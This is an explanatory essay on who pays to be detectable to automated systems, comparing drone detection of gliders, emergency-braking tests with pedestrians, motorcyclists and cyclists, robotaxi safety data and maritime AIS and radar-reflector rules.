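# Who pays to make themselves detectable to automated systems

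## What does it mean to be detectable to a machine, and who can bear the cost?

Self-driving cars, delivery drones and automated ships have to detect the people and craft around them to avoid hitting them, and their sensors do this imperfectly. The operator can pay for better sensing, or the people at risk can pay to make themselves easier to detect, usually by carrying a reflector or a radio transmitter. Mariners and pilots have argued over that choice for decades. The same choice is now arising on the road, where the people at risk include anyone who walks.

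Wing (2024), Alphabet's drone-delivery company, describes how its drones avoid aircraft around Dallas and Fort Worth. Most aircraft there must carry ADS-B Out (Automatic Dependent Surveillance-Broadcast), a device that works out the aircraft's position from satellite signals and transmits it by radio at least once a second. Wing's drones and their remote pilots monitor these transmissions, and a drone can delay its take-off, change its route or land when an aircraft comes near. But many gliders have no electrical system to power such a device, and US rules exempt them from carrying one. When a glider without the device is nearby, the drone's receiver shows the same thing as it would if the sky were empty.

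The pairing is a little artificial because Wing's drones stay below 400 feet, where gliders seldom fly except when landing, and a remote pilot can always step in. But the reliance on transmissions is common. In the United States, a company needs permission from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to fly a small drone beyond the remote pilot's sight. The FAA had granted more than 1,000 such permissions by December 2025. Most rely on receiving ADS-B, according to *Transforming Aviation* (2026), a Government Accountability Office audit for Congress.

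In this example Wing is the *sensing party*, the operator or maker of the system that has to notice others. The glider pilot is the *sensed party*, the person or craft that has to be noticed. One craft can hold both roles, as when a fishing boat with radar has to notice a kayak and be noticed by a container ship. The glider pilot also looks out for drones, but a parcel drone is hard to spot from a cockpit, and the FAA generally bars small drones from transmitting ADS-B because their numbers could swamp the frequency. A pilot who buys a transmitter therefore makes a collision less likely but gets no signal back from the drone.

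### Detection with and without help

*Cooperative detection* means noticing something because it transmits its own position. *Non-cooperative detection* means noticing it by camera, radar, lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) or microphone, without its help. The FAA's *Normalizing Unmanned Aircraft Systems Beyond Visual Line of Sight Operations* (2026), a notice about proposed drone rules, uses this distinction and defines non-cooperative aircraft as those "not actively broadcasting their location" through ADS-B Out or an approved substitute.

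Engineers use "non-cooperative" neutrally, but in ordinary English it describes someone who refuses to cooperate, which doesn't fit a glider without a battery or a child crossing a street. The negative connotation does appear in technical writing. *A Camera-Cooperative ISAC Framework for Multimodal Non-Cooperative UAVs Sensing* (2026), a paper on spotting drones from mobile-phone masts, contrasts cooperative drones, which report their position over the network, with non-cooperative ones, which it introduces as a threat to public safety. That description may be reasonable for a drone near an airport, but it would be strange for a cyclist.

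Sensing parties have a good physical reason to prefer cooperative detection. A radar sends out a pulse and waits for the echo. The pulse weakens with the square of the distance on the way out, and the echo weakens again on the way back, so the received power P follows

P ∝ σ / R⁴

where R is the distance and σ is the *radar cross-section*, a measure of how strongly the object reflects. If one object has a hundredth of the cross-section of another, the same radar picks it up at only about a third of the distance. A transmitter's signal makes the trip once, so its power falls with R² instead, and it arrives with altitude and speed already in the message. A cheap, low-powered device on the glider can do work that would otherwise take a heavy and power-hungry radar on the drone.

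The method covers only those who take part. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025), a review of the technology, finds that transponders, ADS-B and other onboard sensors are sufficient for avoiding aircraft that carry transponders, but that gliders and ultralights may not carry them and must be detected another way. An operator who depends on transmissions alone has to hope that everyone nearby has a working device, or persuade a regulator to require one.

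### Why sensors miss things

Every sensor on the market has some situation in which it does badly, and the situations differ.

Line of sight is the most general limit on detection. Cameras and lidar cannot detect anything behind a hill or a parked van. People GAO interviewed reported that ADS-B, which uses radio, also works poorly at low altitude, where hills block the signal. Portable transmitters lose more of their signal. In US government tests in 2024, the device's mounting point in the cockpit, its angle and the aircraft's structure each weakened the signal, and the losses could compound.

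Cameras need light, and the object must fill enough of the picture. A glider's fuselage is well under a metre wide, so head-on from two kilometres it spans less than one pixel in a camera that spreads 4,000 pixels across a 90-degree view. The wings are about 20 pixels long and a small fraction of a pixel thick. A glider and a drone flying towards each other at 100 km/h each would cover those two kilometres in 36 seconds. Cloud makes detection harder, and one of GAO's interviewees said cameras have trouble telling aircraft from birds.

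Radar works in the dark, but it relies on echoes, and small objects or those made of fibreglass, wood or fabric reflect little of the pulse. Many radars can also miss slow objects, because they filter out anything nearly still to keep trees and buildings off the screen. Ground radar has a short range and is awkward to move, which keeps the drone operator in one area.

Microphones pick up the sound of engines and propellers, and they work best in quiet, remote places because wind and traffic noise interfere with detection. A soaring glider has no engine running, so it is among the hardest aircraft to detect this way.

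The remaining kind of failure happens in software, after the sensor has captured the object. The software learns to classify patches of pixels or clusters of laser points from labelled examples, and an object unlike those examples may get a low confidence score even when it is large and well lit. A hot-air balloon might get one from a system trained mostly on aeroplanes. *Demonstrating ViSafe* (2025), a paper on camera-based avoidance for fast drones, describes the usual sequence of aligning successive frames, detecting candidate aircraft, tracking them, and filtering out false positives. The filter is needed to keep the drone from swerving for every bird, but a stricter filter also discards more real aircraft, starting with the unusual-looking ones.

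People disagree about how much these failures prove. *Mandatory Electronic Conspicuity Inbound for UK GA* (Bailey, 2026) reports that the UK's Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) wrote in March 2026 that it is not currently possible to expect a drone to detect a crewed aircraft that carries no electronic device. That seems to conflict with American practice, since the FAA has approved cameras, microphones and ground radar for at least one operator each. The CAA probably means "not reliably, on a small drone, at a price that a delivery business can afford". Drone operators reasonably object to adding equipment because a heavier drone does more damage if it hits someone. Still, a physical limit and a high price are different reasons for asking the glider pilot to pay, and regulators and companies tend to conflate them.

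### What the sensed party can do, and what it costs

A sensed party has three options. One is to carry a *passive aid*, which makes the carrier easier to sense without transmitting anything. Examples are reflective clothing and the metal radar reflector on a yacht's mast, which raises σ in the formula above. Passive aids need no battery or agreed radio standard and reveal nothing about who is carrying them, but the sensing party still has to do the detecting.

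Another way to be detectable is to carry a *beacon*, which here means any device that transmits its carrier's position. ADS-B Out is a beacon, and so is a phone app that sends a cyclist's location to nearby cars. A beacon protects its carrier only from those who have a matching receiver.

The last is to change behaviour or stay away, for example by crossing only at the lights or flying somewhere else. The sensing party can do this too. In Britain, drones flown beyond the pilot's sight mostly have to keep to airspace that other aircraft may not enter, which restricts the drones but also shuts out gliders.

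Being detectable, or failing to be, can cost the sensed party four kinds of thing.

1. Buying and maintaining the device. BGA's *Electronic Conspicuity Mandate Consultation* (2026), the British Gliding Association's guidance to its members on a plan to make beacons compulsory, puts a carry-on unit at about £650 and an installed one at around £5,000. The bill can reach £10,000 if other instruments have to go to make room, which may be more than the glider is worth. The association opposes the plan, so it has no reason to lowball, but the £650 is a shop price. Some owners cannot install anything: AOPA, the main US association of private pilots, counts more than 17,000 American aircraft without electrical systems.
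2. Exposing one's position. ADS-B messages are unencrypted, so anyone with a receiver can log them. One of GAO's interviewees said pilots worry that the authorities could use the data to enforce noise rules.
3. Losing legal standing without a device. Under the proposed US drone rule, which was still under federal review on 3 December 2026 according to Ryan (2026), in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*, an aircraft that does not broadcast would in many places have to give way to a drone. On the road, the equivalent would be a court cutting an injured cyclist's damages for lack of a beacon.
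4. Losing access to the space. Britain already has zones that generally require a transponder, and the BGA expects more of them. The plan it opposes goes much further. The CAA's *Consultation launched on making aircraft more visible in UK skies* (2026) proposes compulsory devices on all civil aircraft below 10,000 feet, which is where most gliding happens.

People who carry a beacon pay for it and give up some privacy. Once a rule is in place, people who go without one risk their legal standing and access. These penalties push people to buy beacons, and lawmakers control them more directly than the other burdens. For example, a regulator can't eliminate a transmitter's weight but can let a glider without one keep its right of way.

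### Legibility

The political scientist James C. Scott studied an older version of this pressure in *Seeing Like a State* (1998). He called people and land *legible* when officials could identify, count and compare them from a distance. He described the premodern state as "partially blind" because it knew very little about who its subjects were, where they lived or what they owned. Governments responded largely by making people and land more legible. They pressed people to take permanent surnames, replaced local measures with standard ones, and surveyed land into plots with a named owner for each. The resulting records left out most of local life, but the law enforced them, so a villager whose customary right to use a field had no category on the map could lose that right.

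Drone operators use the same image. *Leading drone operators call on government to unlock the next generation*, published by NATS, Britain's main air traffic control company, reports a call for devices on all aircraft, without which drones would "effectively be flying blind". The remedy, again, is to alter the thing that is hard to read. As with the land survey, the outcome also depends partly on a category in a rulebook. Under the US proposal, a glider that became "non-cooperative" would lose its priority over drones even though nothing about the glider had changed.

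The analogy has limits. Scott's officials wanted taxes and conscripts, so villagers often had good reason to stay hard to read. A drone operator wants a glider's position to avoid hitting it, and the glider pilot also wants to avoid a collision. The idea is most useful for asking who has to adapt to whom, and what else happens to the information.

### Why the question is about weaker parties

The party being detected is often less able to pay. A gliding club buys equipment out of members' subscriptions, while one of the world's richest companies backs the drone operator Wing. That party also faces the most physical risk if detection fails, and so has the most to gain from it. A drone has nobody on board, and a car's steel shell protects its occupants but not a pedestrian.

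Influence over the rules is harder to measure. AOPA complains that drone interests alone led the committee that advised the FAA on long-distance drone flights, and that the committee dismissed pilots' objections. AOPA lost that argument, which is a reason to discount its account somewhat. But the FAA itself says that in January 2026, before it reopened the proposal to public comment, it held two listening sessions on the subject with drone makers and industry associations.

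These patterns have exceptions. A business jet is a sensed party, and a volunteer search team with one drone is a sensing party. Sensed parties with an organisation behind them can also avoid a requirement: the FAA considered requiring ADS-B Out on all crewed aircraft below 500 feet but dropped the idea because of the cost and burden. Whether wealth or bodily risk should decide who pays is a question for theories of fairness. In practice, pilots have licences, registered aircraft and associations that write 16-page responses to regulators, whereas pedestrians have no licence or register, and many of them are children.

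## Which people on the road do automated vehicles fail to detect?

Reflective clothing is the most familiar passive aid on the road, but some cars brake less for a person who wears it. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that US insurers fund, published this result in January 2025 after testing *automatic emergency braking*, which brakes a car when its sensors predict a collision. Most of the evidence on missed road users concerns these systems, because nearly every new car has one and a tester can buy the car and drive it at a dummy. Driverless taxis carry more sensors, so the results don't transfer to them directly.

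### Reflective clothing

In *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*, Kidd and Spivey (2025) drove three 2023 SUVs at 40 km/h towards an adult dummy crossing the road at night. The dummy wore black, black with a reflective running jacket, black with reflective strips on the limbs and joints, or white. They varied the street lighting from none to 20 lux, the level the US highway authority recommends for crossings. In 167 runs, the Honda CR-V hit the dummy 84% of the time, the Mazda CX-5 88% and the Subaru Forester 2%.

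The table gives the average cut in speed before impact on low-beam headlights, where 100% means that the car stopped in time.

| Car | Street lighting | Black clothing | Reflective jacket | Reflective strips | White clothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honda CR-V | None | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Honda CR-V | 20 lux | 39% | 0% | 0% | 62% |
| Mazda CX-5 | None | 30% | 53% | 0% | 38% |
| Mazda CX-5 | 20 lux | 84% | 62% | 0% | 32% |
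| Subaru Forester | None | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Subaru Forester | 20 lux | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Strips on the wrists, knees and ankles help human drivers, who can recognise a walking body from a few moving points, but the Honda and the Mazda never slowed for a dummy wearing them. Kidd and Spivey do not know why, but they guess that the software treated bright strips on a dark background as separate fragments instead of one body. They also suspect that standard test dummies encourage developers to tune software for a narrow range of clothing. According to IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025), the dummy in its ordinary ratings always wears a black shirt and blue trousers, so a developer who tunes for the rating has little reason to worry about people dressed differently.

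The sample was small, with three cars and at most three runs from each side of the road for each combination of clothing and lighting. Real safety gear also puts the strips on fluorescent fabric, which might keep the outline of the body intact. AAA, the US motoring association, tested real gear for *Performance of Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Systems* (2025). Engineers drove four newer cars at a dummy at night without street lighting. Each car made five runs with the dummy in ordinary clothes and five with it in the fluorescent shirt and trousers that American road workers wear. The Toyota Camry avoided the dummy every time. The safety gear helped the Chevrolet Malibu, which avoided three collisions instead of one, and the Tesla Model 3, which avoided five instead of four. The Honda Accord avoided two collisions with the dummy in ordinary clothes. With the dummy in safety gear,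 it gave no warning and hit the dummy at full speed every time.

Together, the four cars avoided 12 of 20 collisions when the pedestrian wore ordinary clothing and 13 of 20 when the pedestrian wore safety gear. Clothing was decisive for a worker in front of the Accord, even though it barely changed the combined total. In daylight, none of the four cars performed worse with the gear.

Road workers can't choose which cars approach them, and they usually have to wear reflective strips. Taking the strips off would probably be a mistake, because drivers recognise them and are still supposed to brake before the automated system does. But a passive aid like this works only if the system detecting it was designed to do so, and some of these systems were not.

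### Night, motorcycles and bicycles

Darkness matters more than clothing because about three-quarters of fatal pedestrian crashes in the United States happen in the dark. IIHS's *Pedestrian crash avoidance systems cut crashes* (2022) found that cars with automatic braking for pedestrians had 27% fewer pedestrian crashes than cars without it, but it found no difference on unlit roads at night. Later that year IIHS began rating these systems at night, and its *Few vehicles excel in new nighttime test of pedestrian autobrake* (2022) gave more than half of the first 23 models a basic score or no credit.

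The systems have since improved a good deal. In AAA's 2019 tests, earlier versions of the same four models never braked for an adult dummy at night in 16 runs. The newer versions avoided hitting it in 60% of runs. Results still vary widely between makers, from the Camry, which avoided the dummy in all five of its runs, to the Malibu, which avoided it in one of five.

Motorcycles are harder for radar and cameras to detect because they are narrower than cars. In IIHS's *Better detection of large trucks, motorcycles would improve front crash prevention* (2023), Jessica Cicchino and David Kidd compared police-reported crash rates in 18 states for cars with and without front crash prevention. The technology cut rear-end crashes with other cars by 53% and with motorcycles by 41%. They estimated that closing this gap would prevent about 500 motorcycle crashes a year. In a companion track test, five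 cars gave a collision warning in about nine of ten approaches to a standard car target and about seven of ten approaches to a motorcycle target. All five had IIHS's top rating, which at the time was based only on tests with a car-shaped target at 12 and 25 mph.

IIHS then replaced that test with a harder one that includes a motorcycle target, approached at 31, 37 and 43 mph. *Automakers make big strides in front crash prevention* (2025) covers 30 vehicles, of which 22 rated good or acceptable. Vehicles rated good stopped for the motorcycle in most runs. In the 43 mph runs, every vehicle rated acceptable hit it, some while still travelling at more than 25 mph. All seven vehicles rated poor hit it in the 31 mph runs, the slowest in the test.

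IIHS (2026) now requires at least an acceptable result for its highest award, and more than 77% of the 2026 models it had tested by March reached that level. That is progress, but if the 2025 pattern holds, some of those cars would still hit a motorcycle at 43 mph. Commercial vehicles do worse, with marginal and poor ratings common among the cargo vans and heavy pickups that IIHS (2026) tested in October.

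Bicycles have received less attention in the United States, where 1,105 cyclists died in crashes with motor vehicles in 2022. *The crash reduction potential of automatic emergency braking systems*, an IIHS study, measured how two systems responded to a bicycle target. Both worked by day but barely slowed at night, on low beams, when approaching the target from behind. A system that handled every scenario well could address up to 600 fatal crashes a year, more than half the total, though no system handles every crash. Evidence from real roads is thin and mixed. IIHS's *Subaru’s bicyclist detection shows positive results* (2023) found that early versions of Subaru's system prevented crashes with cyclists riding alongside traffic but only modestly reduced bicycle crashes overall.

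### Children, skin colour and disability

Besides the clothing tests, some studies examine whether detection depends on who the person is. They use recorded images and measure the *miss rate*, the share of pedestrians in the images that the software fails to mark.

Wilson, Hoffman and Morgenstern started much of the debate in 2019 with *Predictive Inequity in Object Detection*. They had annotators sort the pedestrians in a public collection of American driving footage into lighter-skinned and darker-skinned groups, then ran standard detection software on the images. The software was about five percentage points less accurate on average for the darker-skinned group. Neither the time of day nor whether pedestrians were partly hidden accounted for the gap. Critics replied that the software and images were research material that no carmaker had to use.

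Li and colleagues (2023) ran eight pedestrian detectors on more than 8,000 street images. The detectors missed children about 20 percentage points more often than adults, and darker-skinned people about 7.5 points more often than lighter-skinned people. The age finding is the firmer of the two. A later version of the paper kept it as the main result but left the skin-colour figure out of the abstract. The skin-colour comparison also used far fewer labelled people, because skin colour is hard to judge when a person appears small and often blurred.

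Detectors could miss children more often than adults because of size alone, without any fault in their design. A six-year-old fills less than half as many pixels as an adult at the same distance, and all detectors do worse on small objects. To tell whether design also plays a part, a researcher has to compare people of equal size in the image. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (2025) includes that comparison. It tested eight detectors on a European street dataset and grouped pedestrians by pose and by which parts of the body were hidden, instead of by age or skin. The detectors missed people more often when they stood with their legs together or appeared side-on, and hiding the lower body reduced detection more than hiding the head. The detectors seem to rely heavily on seeing a pair of striding legs. This could put people who don't walk that way at a disadvantage, although the study did not test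 wheelchair users.

Evidence on disability is mostly anecdotal, and the best-known anecdote comes from Jutta Treviranus, who directs the Inclusive Design Research Centre in Toronto. She tested simulated vehicles with a recording of a friend who moves her wheelchair backwards by pushing with her feet. The models predicted the friend would travel the other way, and drove into her. The developers said the models were immature and would improve with more examples of wheelchair users. After this training, the models hit her with greater confidence, because most people in wheelchairs face the way they are going.

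One simulation can't establish how often this happens, and Treviranus has not said that any vehicle on the road used the models. In this case, the software detected the wheelchair correctly but mispredicted its user's movement because it assumed she would move like the average wheelchair user. Adding training data helps with groups that are scarce in it, but may make predictions worse for a person who differs from her own group. A reflective jacket would not have helped her, and neither would a transmitter that sent only her position, because the software would have made the same prediction about her next move.

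### Crashes between driver assistance and motorcycles

Driver-assistance systems go further than emergency braking, steering and holding speed for long stretches while the driver is supposed to keep watching. In July 2022, Teslas struck and killed motorcyclists from behind in Riverside, California, and in Draper, Utah. The Utah driver told police that Autopilot, Tesla's assistance system, was on. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, sent investigators to both crashes. In April 2024, a Tesla running the company's more advanced Full Self-Driving software killed a motorcyclist near Seattle while its driver was looking at a phone.

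NHTSA closed its main Autopilot investigation that same month, after reviewing 956 crashes of all kinds. In 211 of them, the front of the Tesla had hit something that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid. NHTSA concluded that Tesla's checks on driver attention were too weak for the freedom the system gave drivers, but it published no miss rate for motorcycles. It also did not rule on a popular theory that the cameras mistake a cruiser's two low tail-lights for a car far ahead. Public figures don't show how many motorcyclists the system avoided, so we can't tell from the crashes whether riders face more danger from an assisted Tesla than from an unassisted one.

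Driver inattention is not limited to Teslas. Axios' *Car safety tech cuts crashes, insurance claims* (2026) reports that the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates crashes but does not regulate carmakers, blamed two fatal crashes partly on drivers who relied too much on Ford's hands-free system. NHTSA was escalating its investigation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving at the same time. When such a system fails to detect a motorcyclist, the rider's safety depends on the driver paying attention.

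### Driverless taxis

The evidence on driverless taxis is more favourable. In a 2025 study, Kusano and colleagues, who work for Alphabet's robotaxi company Waymo, compared 56.7 million miles of the company's driverless travel with estimates of how often human drivers crash in the same cities. Waymo's cars had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 82% fewer that injured cyclists or motorcyclists. IIHS, which has no stake in Waymo, has also reported that the company's driverless cars crash less often than people do.

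Waymo's staff chose the comparison, and its result depends on how many minor crashes by human drivers go unreported. But a gap of 82% or more could shrink a lot and still favour Waymo, and a system that regularly missed pedestrians would be unlikely to produce such a gap. The figures do not break pedestrians down by age, skin colour or disability. A fleet could be far safer than human drivers on average and still be relatively unsafe for wheelchair users, who are involved in too few crashes to noticeably affect the total.

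Equipment probably explains part of the difference. Waymo's cars combine cameras with radar and lidar, and lidar works on an unlit street because it supplies its own light. Most private cars have one or more cameras and perhaps a radar. It is possible to detect people at night, but the makers of these cars settled for less expensive sensors and rely on the driver to see anyone the sensors miss.

### Misses that come from physics and misses that come from design

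Some misses really are beyond any onboard sensor. Suppose that a child runs out at 8 km/h from behind a van parked one metre from a car's path. The child reaches the path about 0.45 seconds after coming into view. A car at 40 km/h covers five metres in that time. Braking as hard as a tyre on dry asphalt allows, about 1 g, it needs a stopping distance of

d = v² / 2a = (11.1 m/s)² / (2 × 9.8 m/s²) ≈ 6.3 m

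so if it is five metres away when the child appears, it hits the child at about 18 km/h even if it brakes instantly. At 30 km/h it needs only about 3.5 metres and can just stop. No better sensor or computer on the car changes this. A radio signal can pass around the van, and this is the strongest technical argument for having people on the road carry beacons.

Even when a person is hidden from the car's sensors, the company operating the car chooses its speed. In January 2026 a Waymo car hit a child who ran out from behind a double-parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica. Waymo said that the car braked from 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact and that an attentive human driver would have hit the child at a higher speed. That may well be true, but a critic could still ask why the car was going 17 mph past a double-parked vehicle near a school.

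Test results often mix failures to recognise people with failures to see them in time. The Verge Today's *AAA study automatic emergency braking pedestrian detection* (2019) reports that cars at 20 mph in daylight hit an adult dummy in 60% of runs and a child-sized one in 89%, as though only the dummy's size had changed. In AAA's test, the child dummy also ran out from between two parked cars, so some of the extra collisions happened because the cars had less time to react, not because they were worse at recognising children. Testers can include hidden people fairly if they choose a speed at which a good system can stop. Euro NCAP's *AEB Cyclist* describes a test by Europe's main car-rating programme in which parked vehicles hide a cyclist at first.

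In the clothing tests, cars missed a dummy that was in plain view. The Subaru stopped for it in nearly every run using a pair of cameras and no radar, while the two cars that did badly had both cameras and radar. A pair of cameras can measure distance by comparing two views, as human eyes do, so the Subaru's system may depend less on recognising a standard human shape. This explanation is plausible, but the test did not establish it. The car's own lights can also help. With the dummy in black and no street lights, high beams raised the Honda's average speed reduction from 0% to 40% and the Mazda's from 30% to 68%.

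Motorcycles are an intermediate case, since their narrow shape makes them harder to detect with equipment at any given price. But cars with a good rating mostly stop for a motorcycle at up to 43 mph, so a car that misses one at 31 mph does so because of a decision about its equipment or software. Cost is a weaker excuse than it used to be, since more than a dozen models that start below $30,000 hold IIHS's highest award for 2026, and the cheapest of them costs $22,290. A better system adds something to the price of each car, but buyers of these models already get one.

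### What regulators require

In the United States, the minimum standard for automatic emergency braking is currently voluntary. Twenty carmakers promised in 2016 to fit the technology to nearly all their light vehicles, and IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026) reports that the last of them met the target this year. To qualify, a system only has to slow the car by 10 mph in one of two tests, run at 12 and 25 mph, or by 5 mph in both, and it doesn't have to respond to pedestrians.

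A binding standard exists but has not taken effect. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024), which the industry calls FMVSS 127, will require all new cars and light trucks to brake for vehicles ahead and for pedestrians. According to *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026), a car must avoid hitting the vehicle ahead at up to 62 mph, detect pedestrians in daylight and darkness, and brake automatically for them at up to 45 mph. The rule also covers pedestrians who step out from behind something, and NHTSA corrected an error in the test for this in November 2024. NHTSA estimated that the rule would save at least 360 lives a year.

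Carmakers sued over the automatic emergency braking mandate in January 2025, and the court has paused the case while the government reconsiders. On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the main deadline from September 2029 to September 2031 (*Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*). Its administrator, Jonathan Morrison, said the technology "has not progressed as much as expected". NHTSA cited its own tests of 2025 models, which had trouble consistently avoiding contact at high speed and in low light. The public has 60 days to comment, and the 2029 deadline stands until NHTSA adopts the change.

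*Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026) quotes Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a US campaign group, which calls the delay unnecessary. The group finds it odd that the same department is speeding up approval of driverless cars, which also rely on automatic braking. NHTSA complains that progress is slow while IIHS praises it as fast, but they are measuring different things. IIHS awards points for slowing down substantially at up to 43 mph, whereas FMVSS 127 requires cars to avoid contact entirely at much higher speeds. A carmaker can do well on the IIHS test and still be years from meeting FMVSS 127. That could justify a later deadline for the 62 mph requirement. It is a weaker reason to postpone the pedestrian requirement, since one of the cars AAA tested already avoids the dummy every time at 25 mph in the dark.

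The international counterpart is UN Regulation 152, which the European Union and many other countries apply and the United States does not. It requires cars to brake for other cars, pedestrians and, since a later amendment, bicycles. Every new car sold in the EU has had to meet the pedestrian and bicycle requirements since July 2026. But the regulation sets performance levels for daylight, and it covers pedestrians and cyclists only when the car is travelling at 20 to 60 km/h.

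Each rule therefore leaves out people whom the other covers. FMVSS 127 has no cyclist test, and UN Regulation 152 sets no performance level for a pedestrian on an unlit road, where the danger is greatest. Neither rule requires a test with a motorcycle. Nor does either use a dummy in a wheelchair or in a road worker's reflective clothing, so a car that does not respond to either can be legal in both the US and Europe.

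## How did shipping divide the work of seeing and being seen?

The law requires every vessel at sea to look out for others, and most vessels to make themselves visible too. The rules come from two treaties under the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping.

Rule 5 of the 1972 collision regulations (COLREGs) requires every vessel to keep "a proper look-out by sight and hearing" at all times, and to use any other means that suits the conditions, which on most ships includes radar. The rule makes no exception for craft that are hard to see. Unlike the proposed US drone rule, the COLREGs don't make priority depend on equipment. A ship under engine generally has to keep clear of a yacht under sail, even if the yacht never appears on its radar.

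The duty to be seen began with lamps, before radio existed. At night a small yacht must show sidelights visible for one mile and a stern light visible for two. Electronic requirements came later and depend mainly on the vessel's size.

### What each vessel has to carry

Regulation 19 of *SOLAS Chapter V*, the navigation chapter of the Safety of Life at Sea convention, sets the electronic requirements. It measures ships in gross tonnage, which reflects internal volume, not weight. A vessel of 150 gross tonnage might be 25 to 30 metres long.

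The main requirement is AIS, the Automatic Identification System. A ship with AIS broadcasts its identity, position, course and speed over VHF radio and receives the same information from other ships. The European Union and the United States have extended the requirement to smaller commercial craft. AIS sets come in a full-power version, Class A, and a cheaper version for small craft, Class B.

| Vessel | Required equipment | Deadline for existing vessels |
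|---|---|---|
| Under 150 gross tonnage, worldwide | Radar reflector, "if practicable" | In force since July 2002 |
| Passenger ships of any size; other ships of 300 gross tonnage or more on international voyages; cargo ships of 500 or more on domestic ones | AIS, Class A | In stages from 2003 to 2008 |
| EU fishing vessels over 15 metres | AIS, Class A | In stages from 2012 to 2014 |
| US commercial vessels of 65 feet (20 metres) or more, including fishing boats | AIS; fishing boats may use Class B | March 2016 |

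The worldwide AIS rule took effect in stages, with the largest ships near the front. New ships had to have AIS from July 2002. Existing passenger ships on international voyages had until July 2003, and tankers until their first safety survey after that. Other ships were due to follow in order of size, from those of 50,000 gross tonnage or more in 2004 to those of 300 to 3,000 in 2007. After the attacks of September 2001, governments wanted to track shipping sooner and moved the later international deadlines up to the end of 2004.

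The owners of large ships were generally the first to pay. An AIS set costing a few thousand dollars was a trivial expense for a tanker owner, who also benefited because the regulation requires AIS to receive as well as transmit. Each ship that joined could see the others and be seen by them. A yacht owner could buy a cheap receiver and watch the big ships without transmitting anything.

But large steel ships were already the easiest vessels to find on radar. The craft that radar was most likely to miss were covered only by the reflector rule, which is weak. The convention lets each country decide how far regulation 19 applies to ships below 150 gross tonnage, according to *MGN 610 (M+F) Amendment 1 Navigation* from Britain's Maritime and Coastguard Agency. Where the rule applies, much depends on the meaning of "practicable". The Royal Yachting Association's *SOLAS V regulations* interprets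 it strictly, saying that anyone who can fit a reflector should.

The EU extended AIS to fishing boats in a 2009 directive. Its preamble cites collisions in which merchant ships had clearly not seen fishing vessels, or fishing vessels had not seen them. The boats had to buy Class A, the same type that tankers carry. Larger boats again had earlier deadlines, with those over 24 metres due in May 2012 and those between 15 and 18 metres in May 2014. The European Fisheries Fund (2007 to 2013) could pay part of the cost of safety improvements on boats at least five years old, though an owner's chance of a grant depended on the national programme.

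In the United States, a 2015 Coast Guard rule widened an earlier AIS requirement that had mostly covered ships on international voyages and in busy ports, and extended it to towing vessels at least 26 feet long with more than 600 horsepower. Owners paid for the equipment, but the Coast Guard let fishing boats use the cheaper Class B type. Neither the EU nor the US rule covers private yachts. AIS also reduces fishing crews' privacy, because it reveals where they fish.

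### Why a bigger echo adds little range

A radar reflector is usually a set of metal plates that meet at right angles, so that a pulse arriving from almost any direction bounces back towards the ship that sent it. The reflector increases the boat's radar cross-section, σ, which mariners also call its echoing area. Since the echo fades with the fourth power of distance, the greatest distance at which a given radar can pick up the boat is

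R_max ∝ σ^(1/4)

Detection range grows with the fourth root of the echoing area, so five times the area gives 5^(1/4) ≈ 1.5 times the range, and doubling the range takes 16 times the area.

The echoing area of a radar reflector made from a corner of metal plates grows with the fourth power of its width, so a reflector twice as wide returns about 16 times the echo and can be detected at twice the range. But it needs four times as much metal and catches four times as much wind, at the top of a mast, where weight does the most to make a small boat roll. The owner of a large yacht can accept that, but a smaller boat soon has no room for a larger reflector.

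The only interference the formula includes is the radar's own electrical noise. Close to the ship, the boat must also stand out from the echoes of waves, which radar operators call sea clutter. Clutter is worst at short range, where a collision becomes imminent.

### The loss of the Ouzo

On the evening of 20 August 2006, three friends left the Isle of Wight for Dartmouth in the Ouzo, a 7.75-metre yacht. Searchers recovered their bodies from the English Channel on 22 and 23 August but never found the boat. The Marine Accident Investigation Branch (MAIB), which investigates accidents at sea for the British government, concluded in its *Report on the investigation of the loss of the sailing yacht Ouzo* (2007) that the 177-metre ferry Pride of Bilbao had either hit the yacht at 01:07 on 21 August or passed so close that its wash swamped her.

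The case is circumstantial. A lookout glimpsed a small yacht with two white sails, the timing fitted Ouzo's likely course, and a computer model traced one body's drift back to within about a mile of the ferry. No other yacht reported a near miss. A jury later acquitted the ferry's officer of the watch of manslaughter.

The ferry was travelling at 19 knots when the lookout noticed a dim white light about 300 metres ahead, leaving roughly half a minute to react. MAIB found that several things had probably weakened his night vision.

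- He had arrived on the bridge only nine minutes earlier from brightly lit decks. Eyes need 20 to 30 minutes to adapt fully to the dark.
- He had passed through a chartroom where the officer had taken the red filter off the lamp, and its white light was still leaking into the bridge.
- His glasses had light-sensitive lenses that let through no more than 80% of the light even at night, which opticians had not fully appreciated before the investigation.

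Both of the ferry's radars worked, but the recorded picture from one shows no trace of the yacht, and the other probably did not show it either. The officer had checked the screen three minutes before the sighting, when the yacht was about a mile ahead. The radar was set to suppress wave echoes automatically, and he had not switched to manual control, which gives a better chance of finding small craft. Earlier that evening, the port's radar had tracked what was almost certainly the Ouzo for well over an hour in sheltered water. Once the yacht was out among the waves, its echo became too weak to detect.

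The crew owned a reflector and usually hoisted it at night, though nobody knows whether they did so this time. It was a common type made of flat plates that slot together. These reflectors work best in the "catch rain" position, with one pocket facing straight up, but many are sold with holes that make them hang 45 degrees away from it. A few degrees of tilt also cut the echo sharply, and a yacht under sail leans much of the time. Experts from QinetiQ, a British defence research company, estimated that even with the reflector up, the ferry's radar would have had at best a 50% chance of detecting the yacht at close range.

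AIS would not have helped either, because the ferry's radar screen did not display the positions its AIS set received. MAIB expected this to improve, and IMO standards have required new ship radars to show AIS targets since July 2008.

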